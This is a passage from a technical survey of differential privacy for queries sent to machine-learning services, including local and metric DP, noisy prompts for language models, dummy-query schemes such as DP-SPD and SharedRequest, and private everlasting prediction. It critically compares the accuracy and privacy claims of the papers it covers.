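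| 8 | 75.3% | 5.6 | 37.8% | 69.3% | 96.8% |
| 6 | 73.9% | 4.2 | 27.8% | 53.8% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 43.4% | 2.8 | 15.9% | 36.0% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 1.4 | 10.3% | 20.0% | 31.1% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 0.7 | 10.5% | 14.2% | 18.3% |

Only noisy queries carry a privacy guarantee for the query, so a new client who sends a clean picture has no such guarantee. The 75.9% figure measures only how well a provider can learn from people who protected their training examples. When clients add noise to their queries, accuracy is 45.0% at ε = 7 and falls to chance by ε = 1.4, compared with 86.3% without any noise. Three older methods of adding noise did no better than chance on noisy CIFAR-10 queries at any ε in the table.

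The ceiling for Laplace noise comes from an idealised encoder that turns every picture of a class into the same 32 numbers and places the ten classes as far apart as the limit *l* allows. The ceiling is approximate because Mansbridge and colleagues did not prove that their placement is optimal, although simulations with up to three numbers and six classes supported it. Their real encoder falls well short of the ceiling, partly because they built it for many possible tasks, so its output describes more than the picture's class. An encoder built for one task could come closer, but a perfect one would already have classified the picture on the client's device.

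Much of this accuracy loss also seems avoidable. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a simple formula applied to 32 numbers, and the client's device already runs the encoder, which takes more computation. If the provider also sent the client the classifier, the client could get the clean-query accuracy without sending anything. Noisy queries make sense only where the provider will not release its classifier or the client cannot run it.

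### The people whose data trained the encoder

Every client receives the encoder, so any client can attack it to learn about the records used to train it. If those records are sensitive, the encoder needs its own central DP guarantee, separate from the client's local one.

Mansbridge and colleagues trained such encoders with a local ε of 10 and tested them on clean queries. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 86.1% with an ordinary encoder to 78.6% with one trained at central ε = 5, and to 72.6% at central ε = 1. On a larger set of loan records, accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.7% to 63.2% at central ε = 1.

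### Asking more than once

Each new randomisation of the same record gives the provider more evidence about it. Basic composition applies here too, as *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states for text that users randomise themselves, so twenty queries at ε = 1 add up to ε = 20. At ε = 20, the ceiling for ten conditions is practically 100%.

The provider can exploit this by counting replies. Suppose a patient answers the same yes/no question twenty times, using fresh randomised response at ε = 1 each time. Each reply is true with probability 73%, but the majority of the twenty is right 98.5% of the time (if the provider breaks ties at random). All twenty replies are true about once in 500 cases, and the provider's odds on the true answer then rise by the full factor of e²⁰ that composition allows.

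A patient who wants a total of ε = 1 for twenty queries can use only ε = 0.05 for each. If ten conditions are equally likely, a single answer can then be correct at most 10.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

If the record stays the same, the client can instead add noise once and send the same noisy copy every time. The provider then learns nothing more about the record from repeated queries, and the client can put the copy through any number of classifiers. However, the errors no longer average out for the client either, and the provider can recognise the copy and link the queries. When the record changes, for example because a patient submits a new blood test every month, the client needs fresh noise, and the privacy losses add up again for whatever has stayed the same.

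### Using noisy queries to train a local model

*Noisy Data Meets Privacy* (Li, Mehta and Lie, 2024) uses the fact that a noisy copy can be reused without limit. Its system, LDPKiT, is for someone with many private records to label, such as a clinic with 1,500 pictures of tissue samples.

1. The clinic adds Laplace noise once to each picture.
2. It makes new pictures by averaging the noisy ones in pairs, pixel by pixel. With 1,500 pictures, this gives 1,500 × 1,499, or about 2.2 million, queries. (Half of these are redundant, since averaging A with B gives the same picture as averaging B with A.)
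3. The provider's model returns a label for each query.
4. The clinic trains its own smaller model on the queries and labels, and runs it on the original, clean pictures.

The second step uses only noisy pictures, so by post-processing it adds no privacy loss. Li and colleagues compared it with a variant that creates extra queries by adding a second layer of random noise to each picture. They also measured the accuracy of the provider's labels when the clinic sent each noisy picture only once.

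| Pictures | Stated ε | Provider's labels for noisy pictures | Local model, second layer of noise | Local model, averaged pairs | Provider's model, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.0 | 21.1% | 84.9% | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| House numbers | 1.25 | 11.9% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 2.0 | 28.7% | 68.5% | 81.8% | 93.3% |
| Tissue samples | 10.0 | 28.7% | 43.9% | 82.1% | 86.2% |

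At ε = 1.25, the accuracy ceiling for ten classes is 28%, but the local model for house numbers reaches 82.7%. It can exceed the ceiling because the proof applies to a classifier that receives only the noisy record, while the local model receives the clean one. Averaging helps here because the local model learns about house numbers in general from many noisy examples, and the clinic then applies the model to a picture that never leaves the building. The local model was right on 87.1% of house numbers that were not used in the queries, so later patients would not need to send anything.

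The privacy guarantee is probably much weaker than these values of ε suggest. *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal et al., 2020) notes that full local DP requires that any picture could become any other, and that strong privacy then leaves only random black and white images. The proof for LDPKiT, by contrast, covers adding noise to a single value, and a house-number picture has 3,072 values. If ε = 15 covered all of them together, the average error on each would be about 205 times the range of a pixel, and no classifier could read the number. But the provider's model labelled 89.4% of the pictures correctly at ε = 15. The stated ε therefore seems to apply to each pixel value, in which case ε = 1.25 could mean up to 3,840 for the whole picture, which is too large for the formula to guarantee any privacy.

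Mansbridge and colleagues' results on clean queries are a better guide to what this approach can do when the guarantee covers the whole record. They also trained their classifier on noisy examples and then applied it to clean images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.9% at ε = 6 but only 43.4% at ε = 4.

LDPKiT also needs many records and queries. With 125 private house-number pictures, which allow 15,500 queries, the local model did no better than guessing. With 1,500 pictures at ε = 1.5, it reached 62% accuracy after 250,000 queries and 77% after 500,000. A hospital department could meet these requirements, but a patient with one record could not. Li and colleagues add that the guarantee weakens when the records are related, as five pictures of the same patient would be. The provider may also object, because people steal models by training copies on their answers. Li and colleagues argue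 that their use is legitimate because the copy is less accurate than the original and the clinic has paid for every query.

### Strict local DP for language models

A prompt is much harder to protect than a choice among ten classes, because each token can be any of tens of thousands. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a practical system that keeps strict local DP for each token. The client's device compresses the token's embedding from 4,096 numbers to 128 and randomly rounds each number to one of a few levels. The server expands the result and adds a *soft prompt* in front of it, which is a set of 100 trained vectors that reduce the effect of the noise on the language model.

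On Wikipedia text, the soft prompt cut the model's *perplexity*, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 2,739 to 16.8 at one noise setting. A perplexity of 16.8 corresponds to choosing among about 17 equally likely tokens.

However, that setting has μ = 52 for telling two tokens apart. In their audit, Mitchell and colleagues treated a μ above 1.35 as worrying. The strongest privacy setting for which Gu and colleagues report perplexity is μ = 20. At that setting, an ideal attacker choosing between two tokens is wrong about once in 10²³ attempts. Even with so little privacy, perplexity was at best 116. The privacy loss also grows with the length of the prompt, and μ is ten times as large for 100 tokens as for one.

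Gu and colleagues instead set the noise according to how well an actual attack does. The attack matches each noisy embedding to the most similar token, and they set the noise so that it recovers a chosen share of the prompt. They then scored how close in meaning the model's continuation was to the real text. For a Llama-3 model on Wikipedia text, the score without noise was 0.773. With noise that let the attack recover 20% of tokens, the score was 0.783 with a soft prompt trained on Wikipedia text, which can raise it above the noise-free score, and 0.756 with one trained on general web text. With noise that let the attack recover 2% of tokens, the scores were 0.562 and 0.514, respectively.

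These figures show that the noise defeats a simple attack, but not how much a better one would recover. The simple attack processes one token at a time. Dong and colleagues trained an attack on entire sequences, and it still worked under DP noise unless the noise badly damaged the output.

*MedPriv-Bench* (2026) also uses local DP at inference time, but for a different purpose. It applies *K*-way randomised response to the tokens of a medical answer. With 20 candidates and ε = 1, the model's top-ranked token is kept 12.5% of the time, and an answer of *T* tokens has a total privacy loss of *T*ε. The provider has already read the question by then, so the randomisation does not hide it. *DP-Fusion* (2025) classes an earlier method, DP-Prompt, as strict local DP for an entire document.

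Most designs for hiding prompts give up the strict guarantee of local DP. Liu and colleagues argue that this guarantee can require too much noise because it ignores meaning. A question about a headache must be as hard to distinguish from one about tax law as from one about migraines. They instead use metric DP, which gives less protection the further apart two texts are.

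## Weaker guarantees for submitted text, images and embeddings

Local DP protects every pair of records equally, but designers can regain accuracy by concentrating that protection on pairs of similar records.

*Metric DP* does this gradually. It needs a distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) between records, and for every pair of records and every set *S* of views it requires

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

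Here ε is the privacy loss per unit of distance. At ε = 1, the factor for two records one unit apart is e, about 2.7, and someone guessing which of the two a client sent is right at most 73% of the time. For records ten units apart, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the limit on accuracy rises to 99.995%, so the inequality still holds but provides almost no protection.

For text, the distance is usually measured between embeddings. The client adds a noise vector with a random direction and length to the embedding. The noise vector's probability density falls by a factor of e each time its length grows by 1/ε, so moving the embedding by a distance *d* changes the density of any result by a factor of at most e^(ε*d*). If an embedding has *n* numbers, the average length of the noise is *n*/ε.

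The choice of distance determines what the client can hide. Tian and Tandon point out that "uninformed" and "uniformed" differ by one letter but have unrelated meanings, while "uninformed" and "uneducated" are close in meaning but spelled very differently. A distance that tracks meaning helps a patient hide a detail, such as whether their headaches are migraines, but does little to hide that they are asking about their health.

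### Protection within a radius

Tian and Tandon's *inference privacy* applies the usual (ε, δ) inequality only to records at most α apart, but a *chaining rule* extends it to other pairs. Suppose α = 1 and two records are ten units apart. Nine evenly spaced records on the line between them divide the distance into ten steps of length 1, and the inequality applies to each step. In general, for records up to β apart, let *m* be β/α rounded up. Then

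$$\varepsilon_\beta=m\,\varepsilon,\qquad \delta_\beta=\frac{e^{m\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

With ε = 1 and ten steps, the factor is again e¹⁰, and a δ of 10⁻⁵ grows to 0.13. The calculation for group privacy is the same, with the number of changed records in place of the number of steps. Metric DP with a loss of ε per unit of distance also gives ordinary DP with a loss of ελ for inputs within a distance λ of each other, as *Power Mechanism* (Vepakomma and Ponkshe, 2025) notes for an equivalent definition.

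The simplest way to achieve inference privacy is to add Gaussian noise to every number in the record before sending it. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)},$$

or about 4.8α at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Tian and Tandon tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with α = 0.1. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95% to 27%, while a version fine-tuned on noisy pictures reached 67%.

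A radius of 0.1 is tiny for these pictures. If their 3,072 numbers run from 0 to 1, changing every number by 0.0018, about half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, moves a picture the full 0.1. The guarantee at ε = 1 therefore covers only pairs of pictures that look identical. For two pictures ten units apart, the chaining rule gives ε = 100.

### Noise on the answer

The alternative is to run the model on the clean record and add noise to its output. The amount depends on the model's *Lipschitz constant* μ, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Outputs for records within α of each other differ by at most μα, so Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of

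$$\sigma=\frac{\mu\alpha}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)} .$$

Ordinary deep networks can have very large Lipschitz constants, and computing them exactly is infeasible for large networks, so designers use upper bounds. Tian and Tandon found output noise impractical for their ordinary network, so they used one designed to have a constant of at most 1. At ε = 1 and α = 0.1, it classified 61% of pictures correctly with noise on the output and only 12% with noise on the picture. But this kind of network is less accurate even without noise, where it reached 72%, so the fine-tuned ordinary network still did better in this test, at 67% against 61%. At a larger radius, the constrained network did better, at 44% against 36%, though both did badly.

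Output noise also protects against a different observer, whoever receives the answer. In Tian and Tandon's design, the client adds the noise before releasing the answer, so the client must already have the clean answer. If the model runs on the client's device, the noise limits what an insurer who receives the answer can learn about the record. If the provider runs the model, it already has the raw record, and the noise can protect the client only from people who see the answer later.

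### Testing a picture before sending it

Output noise can protect a client's data from the provider if the client runs an encoder on their own device and sends only its noisy output. The noise then has to scale with the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

The largest constant over all possible pictures would often require far more noise than a typical picture needs. A smaller constant, valid only near the client's picture, would allow less noise, but choosing the noise to suit the picture could reveal something about the picture. Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues, in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*, adapt a known method to solve this:

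1. **Propose.** The client takes a bound on the encoder's sensitivity that was fixed in advance. Singh and colleagues use the average sensitivity on the training pictures plus three standard deviations.
2. **Test.** The device finds how far it can move from the client's picture before the encoder's local Lipschitz constant exceeds the bound. It halves this distance, adds noise to it and compares the result with a threshold.
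3. **Release.** If the result is above the threshold, the device adds Laplace noise in proportion to the bound and sends the noisy encoding. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The test and the release each use up ε, for a total of 2ε. The guarantee covers pictures within a distance *R* of each other, as measured by a separate network that places similar pictures close together. Singh and colleagues compared eight ways of training the encoder. The table shows the best accuracy at each ε.

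| Task | Guessing | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 51% | 75% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Clothing | 10% | 37% | 55% | 68% | 72% | 78% |
| Faces, two classes | 50% | 65% | 69% | 72% | 72% | 73% |

The calculation took 2 to 3.5 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor. It works only for encoders built from one common type of artificial neuron, which rules out more sophisticated encoders. Unusual pictures may also fail the test. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable because the classifier would probably get such pictures wrong anyway. In a medical service, however, this could leave patients with rare conditions without an answer.

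### Scrambling characters

Text offers more places to add noise. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* applies *K*-way randomised response to each character, using 94 printable characters. At ε = 5.5, a character survives with a probability of 72%, and a six-letter word survives intact 14% of the time. The provider's language model then tries to repair the text and carries out the task. In one example, it turned "cbrr/MpondenXe" back into "correspondence", but it guessed "Halld" for "W_rlan", which was originally the surname Harlan.

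The researchers tested the method on 1,304 medical records, with GPT-4o mini as the provider's model. They counted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers as sensitive.

| ε per character | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 5.5 | 70% | 18% |
| 6.5 | 89% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 91% |

At ε = 5.5, summaries of the repaired records were still close in meaning to summaries of the originals. A second repair attempt raised the share of sensitive words restored from 18% to only 19%.

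The method relies on sensitive words being rare, because a language model restores common words much more easily. Names and phone numbers are often rare, but words that describe a patient's condition, such as "diabetes" or "pregnant", are common. The provider is therefore likely to recover the diagnosis even if it can't recover the name, and it may already know the name from the patient's account.

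### Adding noise to embeddings

*DP-Forward* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to a text's entire embedding matrix, both during fine-tuning and when the model is in use. Unlike most designs in this area, it aims for strict local DP. On three language tasks, its accuracy came close to that of a model without privacy protection. Strict local DP allows this when a task has few possible answers. With two possible answers, the highest achievable accuracy at ε = 3 is 95%.

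Du and colleagues also compared DP-Forward with DP-SGD. DP-Forward reduced the success rate of attacks that recover text from embeddings by up to 88 percentage points, and of attacks that infer sensitive attributes by up to 41 points. DP-SGD failed to protect against these attacks, as one would expect, since its guarantee covers only the training data.

Split-and-Denoise (2024) uses metric DP instead. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the client's device runs only the embedding layer, adds noise to each token's embedding and sends the result to the server, which runs the rest of the model. A small model on the device then tries to remove the effect of the noise from the server's output. The method suits classification but not generating text. It also sends a lot of data. For a Llama-3 model, 1,024 tokens take up more than 16 megabytes.

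Gu and colleagues tested this kind of noise and denoising on the task of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. The AUC was about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Weakening the noise until an attack recovered 40% of the tokens gave up much of the client's privacy but did not raise the AUC.

### Changing the whole prompt

InferDPT (2025) works with services that accept only ordinary text. The client's device replaces each token with a randomly chosen one, favoring similar tokens, and sends the altered prompt to the provider's large model. A smaller model on the device then uses the answer and the original prompt to write the final text.

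Gu and colleagues found that the amount of noise hardly affected the quality of this text. With a compressed Llama-2 as the local model, the text scored 0.742 for closeness in meaning to the real continuation when an attack could recover 2% of the prompt's tokens, and 0.735 when it could recover 20%. Llama-2 on its own scored 0.772, so a client with this setup would get a similar result without sending anything. Gu and colleagues concluded that the local model made little use of the provider's answer because it had the original prompt and could generate the continuation itself.

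*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) alters only the words that the client marks as private. For example, a client seeking career advice for a person working in cybersecurity might mark "cybersecurity" and list other fields as alternatives.

1. The client encrypts the marked word so that only the provider can read it, and sends the request to an intermediary.
2. The intermediary sees the general question and the alternatives but not the marked word. It groups the request with similar ones from other users and adds versions with other fields filled in.
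3. It shuffles the requests and forwards them to the provider, which answers all of them without knowing who sent which.
4. The provider disguises each answer so that only the client who asked can read it.

The provider receives the real question unaltered, so the answers are about as good as usual. On business questions, GPT-4o scored 0.900 with this method and 0.899 without it. The score fell to 0.848 when clients first simplified their questions, which makes them easier to group. InferDPT scored 0.712 at a stated ε of 1. Sharing the cost of the fake questions among many users made the method up to 5.6 times cheaper than having each user pay for their own.

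The client has to trust the intermediary not to work with the provider, and has to mark everything that could reveal sensitive information. A patient who marks "HIV" but not the name of an HIV drug in the same question still reveals that the question is about HIV. Mai and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell real questions from fake ones. It scored up to 63% when the intermediary filtered out implausible fakes, and about 80% without the filtering.

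### Hiding a query among dummies

A client may not have an intermediary or other users with similar questions. DP-SPD, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, creates similar questions on the client's own device.

1. The device splits the query into a beginning and an ending. It adds metric DP noise to the embeddings of the beginning and replaces each with the nearest real token.
2. A small language model on the device reads the noisy beginning and writes *k* alternative endings.
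3. The device adds noise to the real ending and to the dummies, shuffles all *k* + 1 versions and sends them.
4. The server answers every version, and the device keeps the answer to the real one.

In one example, the query begins "what is a biggest salary for Embedded" and the rest is about a developer in the car industry with seven years' experience. One dummy query is about a systems engineer in Bangalore and another is about a firmware engineer in China. All versions share the same noisy beginning, so the server processes it only once. With 24 dummies and a 1,024-token input, a fifth of which was the ending, sharing the beginning cut the processing time from 3.9 seconds to 1.0 second. A single query without dummies took 0.18 seconds.

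Liu and colleagues measured accuracy at ε = 3 with BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The SST-2 task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the QNLI task is to determine whether a passage answers a question. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on both.

| Method | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 92.02% | 91.40% |
| DP-SPD, sending embeddings | 91.06% | 90.36% |
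| DP-SPD, sending tokens | 90.60% | 91.31% |
| SANTEXT+, which replaces words | 83.71% | 81.64% |
| Split-and-Denoise | 72.90% | 63.20% |
| DP-Forward | 51.69% | 49.48% |

In Liu and colleagues' comparison on BERT, DP-Forward does no better than guessing, although Du and colleagues had reported accuracy close to that of a model without privacy protection. When Liu and colleagues tested larger models, they left out the noisy fine-tuning that DP-Forward relies on. If they also left it out for BERT, the comparison is unfair to DP-Forward. DP-Forward's ε also covers a whole text, whereas DP-SPD's applies per unit of distance, so the same value is a much stricter guarantee for DP-Forward.

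To test privacy, Liu and colleagues showed all the versions to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to pick the real one and reconstruct the original query.

| Dummies (*k*) | Chance of guessing right | Real query picked | Query reconstructed exactly | Tokens of full query recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 22.67% | 9.25% | 50.1% |
| 19 | 5% | 13.33% | 6.83% | 48.5% |
| 29 | 3.3% | 10.33% | 5.33% | 48.8% |

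Adding dummies makes the real query harder to find, but the attacker still did 2.3 times as well as chance with nine dummies and 3.1 times as well with 29. The attacker also recovered about half of the query's tokens regardless of the number of dummies, presumably because every version contains the same beginning. If a patient's question begins with the name of their disease, the dummies don't hide it.

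### How much the noise contributes

At ε = 3, the noise changed only 18 of 20,199 tokens in the BERT test on SST-2 of the version of DP-SPD that sends tokens. If the noise leaves each of two tokens unchanged 99.91% of the time, then receiving the first is over 1,000 times as likely when the client sent it as when the client sent the second, so the privacy loss between them is at least 7. The reviews averaged 23 tokens, so the loss between two reviews of that length with no tokens in common would be at least 160.

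The noise must also have been much weaker than the formula for metric DP requires. A BERT embedding has 768 numbers, so at ε = 3 the noise vector should have an average length of 256. The embeddings are only one or two units long, and noise of that length would have changed nearly every token.

Liu and colleagues' other experiments also suggest that the dummies provide most of the protection. On 1,000 real chatbot queries, a large Qwen model scored the same with DP-SPD as with plain text, 72.6% on factual questions and 4.716 out of 5 on open-ended ones. In an attack on such queries with nine dummies, GPT-4o-mini picked the real query 20% of the time and reconstructed it exactly 18.25% of the time, so there was little noise left to undo once it had found the real query.

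Noise reduces accuracy more at lower ε. With Llama-2 on film reviews, noise alone reduced accuracy from 82.0% to 81.2% at ε = 3 and to 66.3% at ε = 1.5. At ε = 1.5, DP-SPD with 29 dummies and no shared beginning brought accuracy back up to 81.2%. Accuracy recovered because DP-SPD adds less noise when there are more dummies, not because dummies help the model read noisy text. DP-SPD relies on a theorem that shuffling compensates for the reduced noise.

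That theorem does not apply to these experiments. Its proof adapts a result about surveys and requires

$$k+1\;\ge\;16\,e^{\varepsilon}\ln(2/\delta),$$

where ε is the loss before shuffling. At ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this means about 3,900 versions of the query, and at ε = 1.5 about 875. Liu and colleagues never used more than 50. At ε = 3, 50 versions would be too few for any δ below 1. The proof also treats every dummy as if it were within one unit of the real ending, which metric DP does not ensure.

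The remaining protection comes from hiding the real query among dummies, so it depends on how convincing the dummies are. A simple attack picks the version that is most predictable according to a language model. On film reviews, it picked the real query on average 98% of the time when the dummies were random tokens and 14% of the time when they were machine-written. With 29 machine-written dummies, it succeeded 21% of the time when the endings made up a fifth of the text and 6% when they made up four fifths.

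On the chatbot queries, this attack did worse than chance, succeeding about 4% of the time with nine dummies. This suggests that the real query tends to be less predictable than the dummies, so an attacker who knows this could look for the least predictable version instead.

Even perfect dummies would not provide a DP guarantee without noise. The real query is always one of the *k* + 1 versions, so the provider can rule out every query that is not on the list. A client who asks the same question twice with fresh dummies also reveals the real one, because it is the only version that appears both times. Liu and colleagues analysed only single queries and left conversations to future work.

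### Why the values of ε are not comparable

Each of these methods has an ε, but it measures something different in each case.

| Method | What ε covers |
|---|---|
| Character-level DP | One character, so a six-letter word has a loss of up to 6ε |
| InferDPT | One token |
| Split-and-Denoise | One unit of distance between embeddings |
| DP-Forward | The embeddings of a whole text |
| Inference privacy | Two records within a radius α |
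| Propose-test-release | Two pictures within a radius *R*, by a learned distance |
| SharedRequest | Replacing the marked words with listed alternatives |
| DP-SPD | One unit of distance, for queries that differ only in the beginning or only in the ending |

Where ε is a loss per unit of distance, its value also depends on the size of the unit. If a developer doubles every number in the embeddings and doubles the noise to match, the provider learns exactly as much as before. But all the distances have doubled, so the stated ε is half as large.

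Mai and colleagues' experiments show how much the definition of the privacy guarantee can affect scores at the same ε. CusText, an earlier method, replaces words with random choices from a short list. At ε = 1 under CusText's original definition, GPT-4o scored 0.473 on the business questions. When Mai and colleagues restricted the replacements to the alternatives that SharedRequest uses, the score rose to 0.694 with ε still at 1, but the guarantee covered fewer pairs of prompts.

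Gu and colleagues adjust the noise in each method until the same simple attack recovers the same share of tokens, and then compare the quality of the answers instead of the values of ε. A client learns more from this than from a table of unrelated ε values, but a method that ranks well could still do badly against a better attack.

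## Protecting a submitted record from other users of the same model

In *private prediction*, the provider adds noise to its answers to protect the people in the training set. This noise does not protect a record that a client submits unaltered.

### Noise in the answers

Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, proposed the technique for services that keep their model secret and give out only answers, such as an online diagnosis tool. Secrecy alone is not enough, because researchers had already carried out membership inference against Amazon's and Google's prediction services using nothing but queries. Let *M*(*D*, *x*) be the provider's randomised answer to the query *x* when its training set is *D*. For every query *x*, every pair of adjacent training sets and every set *S* of answers, private prediction requires

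$$\Pr[M(D,x)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D',x)\in S]+\delta .$$

The definition of private prediction compares answers to the same query under two training sets, as does the guarantee for a classifier trained with DP. In *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, Dagan and Feldman (2019) describe the definition as DP for a single answer with respect to the training data.

The simplest method uses a vote:

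1. The provider splits the training records into separate groups and trains an ordinary classifier on each.
2. When a query arrives, every classifier votes for an answer.
3. The provider draws the answer at random, giving an answer with *v* votes a probability proportional to e^(ε*v*/2).

Each patient's record is in only one group, so changing it moves at most one vote. Suppose 100 classifiers vote 90 to 10 for heart disease on one client's record, and ε = 0.1. The odds of the answer "heart disease" are then e⁴, or about 55 to 1, a probability of 98.2%. If one hospital patient's record had been different, the vote might have been 89 to 11, and the odds would have been lower by a factor of e^0.1, which the guarantee allows. But a second client, whose record gets only 10 votes for heart disease, receives that answer 1.8% of the time, so anyone who sees the answer can tell the two clients apart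 fairly reliably.

Unlike DP training, private prediction requires the provider to keep the classifiers secret, and the privacy loss for the hospitals' patients grows with every answer. But private prediction can need much less training data.

The amount of data a class of classifiers needs depends on its *VC dimension*, the largest number of records that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers that call a patient ill if a blood reading is above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. They can label one patient either way, but with two patients, they can't call the one with the lower reading ill and the other healthy. The number of examples needed to learn a good cut-off without privacy, or to answer one query privately, does not depend on how finely the laboratory measures. But with δ = 0, DP training needs more examples as the number of possible readings grows,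 and if a reading can be any real number, no DP learner exists for this task.

This advantage shrinks as queries accumulate. Under the standard composition rules, answering *T* queries takes about √*T* times as much data as answering one, so 10,000 answers take 100 times as much. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, compared the two approaches on handwritten digits at ε = 1. With δ = 0, a vote among 256 classifiers was best for small numbers of answers, but a DP training method did better from about 80 answers on. With δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD did at least as well as voting for any number of answers. The comparison also favors voting, because it gives each vote twice the weight that the calculation above allows, so the real privacy loss from voting can be twice the stated one. The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) repeats the advice that DP training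 is often the better choice for a service that must answer many queries.

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) gives guarantees that hold for up to a million queries, using a weaker definition of privacy than DP. It again protects the training set.

### Why an endless predictor has to learn from its queries

In *Private Everlasting Prediction*, Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) proved that a provider can't keep answering forever with less data than DP training needs if its answers depend only on the original training set.

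Suppose such a predictor stays accurate and private however many queries it answers. Someone could submit every possible record and put the answers in a table, which is itself a classifier. The table is about as accurate as the predictor, and it satisfies DP for the training set because post-processing preserves DP. Building the table this way is therefore a form of DP training, so the predictor must have had roughly as much data as DP training needs. Changing the classifier from one query to the next doesn't avoid this requirement. The person building the table can submit records at random until each has come up at least once, then pick one of the recorded answers for each record, which leaves the average error the same.

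An endless predictor therefore needs new information. Naor and colleagues mention that the provider could collect fresh records, but they chose to use the queries, which arrive anyway.

If the provider updates its classifier after a patient's query, another user can submit the same test record before and after the update and compare the answers, and any difference is evidence about what the patient sent. A classifier with fixed weights does not have this leak between users.

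*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) describes a predictor whose privacy guarantee covers only the training set, not the queries. When the vote on a query is close, the provider picks a label at random and from then on uses only classifiers that agree with that label. Each close vote can therefore change the answers that later users get. After enough close votes, the remaining classifiers agree on all future queries. If an adversary fixes the queries in advance, the amount of training data needed grows only with a power of log *T*, where *T* is the number of queries, rather than with √*T*, although it grows more steeply with the VC dimension. Yan leaves open whether such a predictor could also protect the queries.

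### Hiding a query from everyone except its sender

Ordinary DP is unsuitable for protecting these queries because it would also limit how much the patient's own answer could depend on the patient's record. The accuracy limit for local DP would then apply, and the answer would be nearly useless at small ε.

Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012) had met the same difficulty in game theory. In *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, they studied a service that collects private information from many people and recommends an action to each. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a phone app that suggests routes to drivers. The app can't suggest a useful route without using the driver's destination, but the routes it suggests to other drivers need not reveal that destination.

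Their solution, *joint DP*, leaves each person's own output out of the guarantee. Let *x*ᵢ be client *i*'s record, *x*₋ᵢ everyone else's records, and *M*₋ᵢ the answers that everyone else receives. For every client *i*, every alternative record *x*ᵢ′ and every set *S* of such answers,

$$\Pr[M_{-i}(x_i,x_{-i})\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{-i}(x_i',x_{-i})\in S]+\delta .$$

The guarantee holds even if all the other clients pool their answers. It doesn't protect against an insurer who obtains the client's own answer, because that answer may depend on the record as strongly as accuracy requires.

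In joint DP, everybody chooses their input before the computation starts, but users of a prediction service arrive one after another, and an attacker can choose each query after seeing earlier answers. Naor and colleagues therefore define *private everlasting prediction* through a game. The attacker names two records, and the provider secretly receives one of them as a query. The attacker chooses every other query, one at a time, and sees every answer except the one to the secret query. What the attacker sees must satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality for the two records. The attacker may instead target one record in the original training set, so the definition also protects the hospitals' patients.

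The guarantee covers one query, so a patient's privacy loss still adds up if several queries repeat the same medical history.

### GenericBBL, round by round

Naor and colleagues prove that such predictors exist by constructing one, GenericBBL. It works in rounds, and each round produces the training set for the next:

1. **Split and train.** The provider divides its labelled records into groups, each about as large as the VC dimension, and trains an ordinary classifier on each group.
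2. **Vote.** For each query, it adds noise to the share of classifiers that vote "yes" and checks whether the result is clearly above or below one half. Clear majorities use up almost none of the privacy budget. Close votes do use it up, and after too many of them the algorithm stops and fails.
3. **Relabel.** The answers given in step 2 contain mistakes, and there may be no single classifier in the class that would have given all of them. At the end of the round, the provider chooses one classifier from the class that fits the data well and uses it to relabel a random selection of the queries.
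4. **Repeat.** The relabelled queries become the next labelled set. Each round aims for half the error of the one before, so that the mistakes don't build up.

The votes can support roughly the square of the number of classifiers before the privacy budget runs out. With a VC dimension of 10 and 1,000 labelled records, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Round | Labelled records | Classifiers | Answers |
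|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

The provider needs to start with more than 100 records, the square of the VC dimension in this example. With exactly 100 records, it could train 10 classifiers and give 100 answers, so the next round would start with no more data than the last. With 50 records, it could train only 5 classifiers and give 25 answers, and would soon run out of data.

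Suppose a patient submits a record during the first round. The record is not used for training until that round ends. In the second round it belongs to at most one of the 1,000 groups, so it can change at most one of the 1,000 votes, and the noise in the vote hides a change of that size from other users. The random selection in step 3 adds protection because most queries never enter a training set.

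### What the guarantee costs

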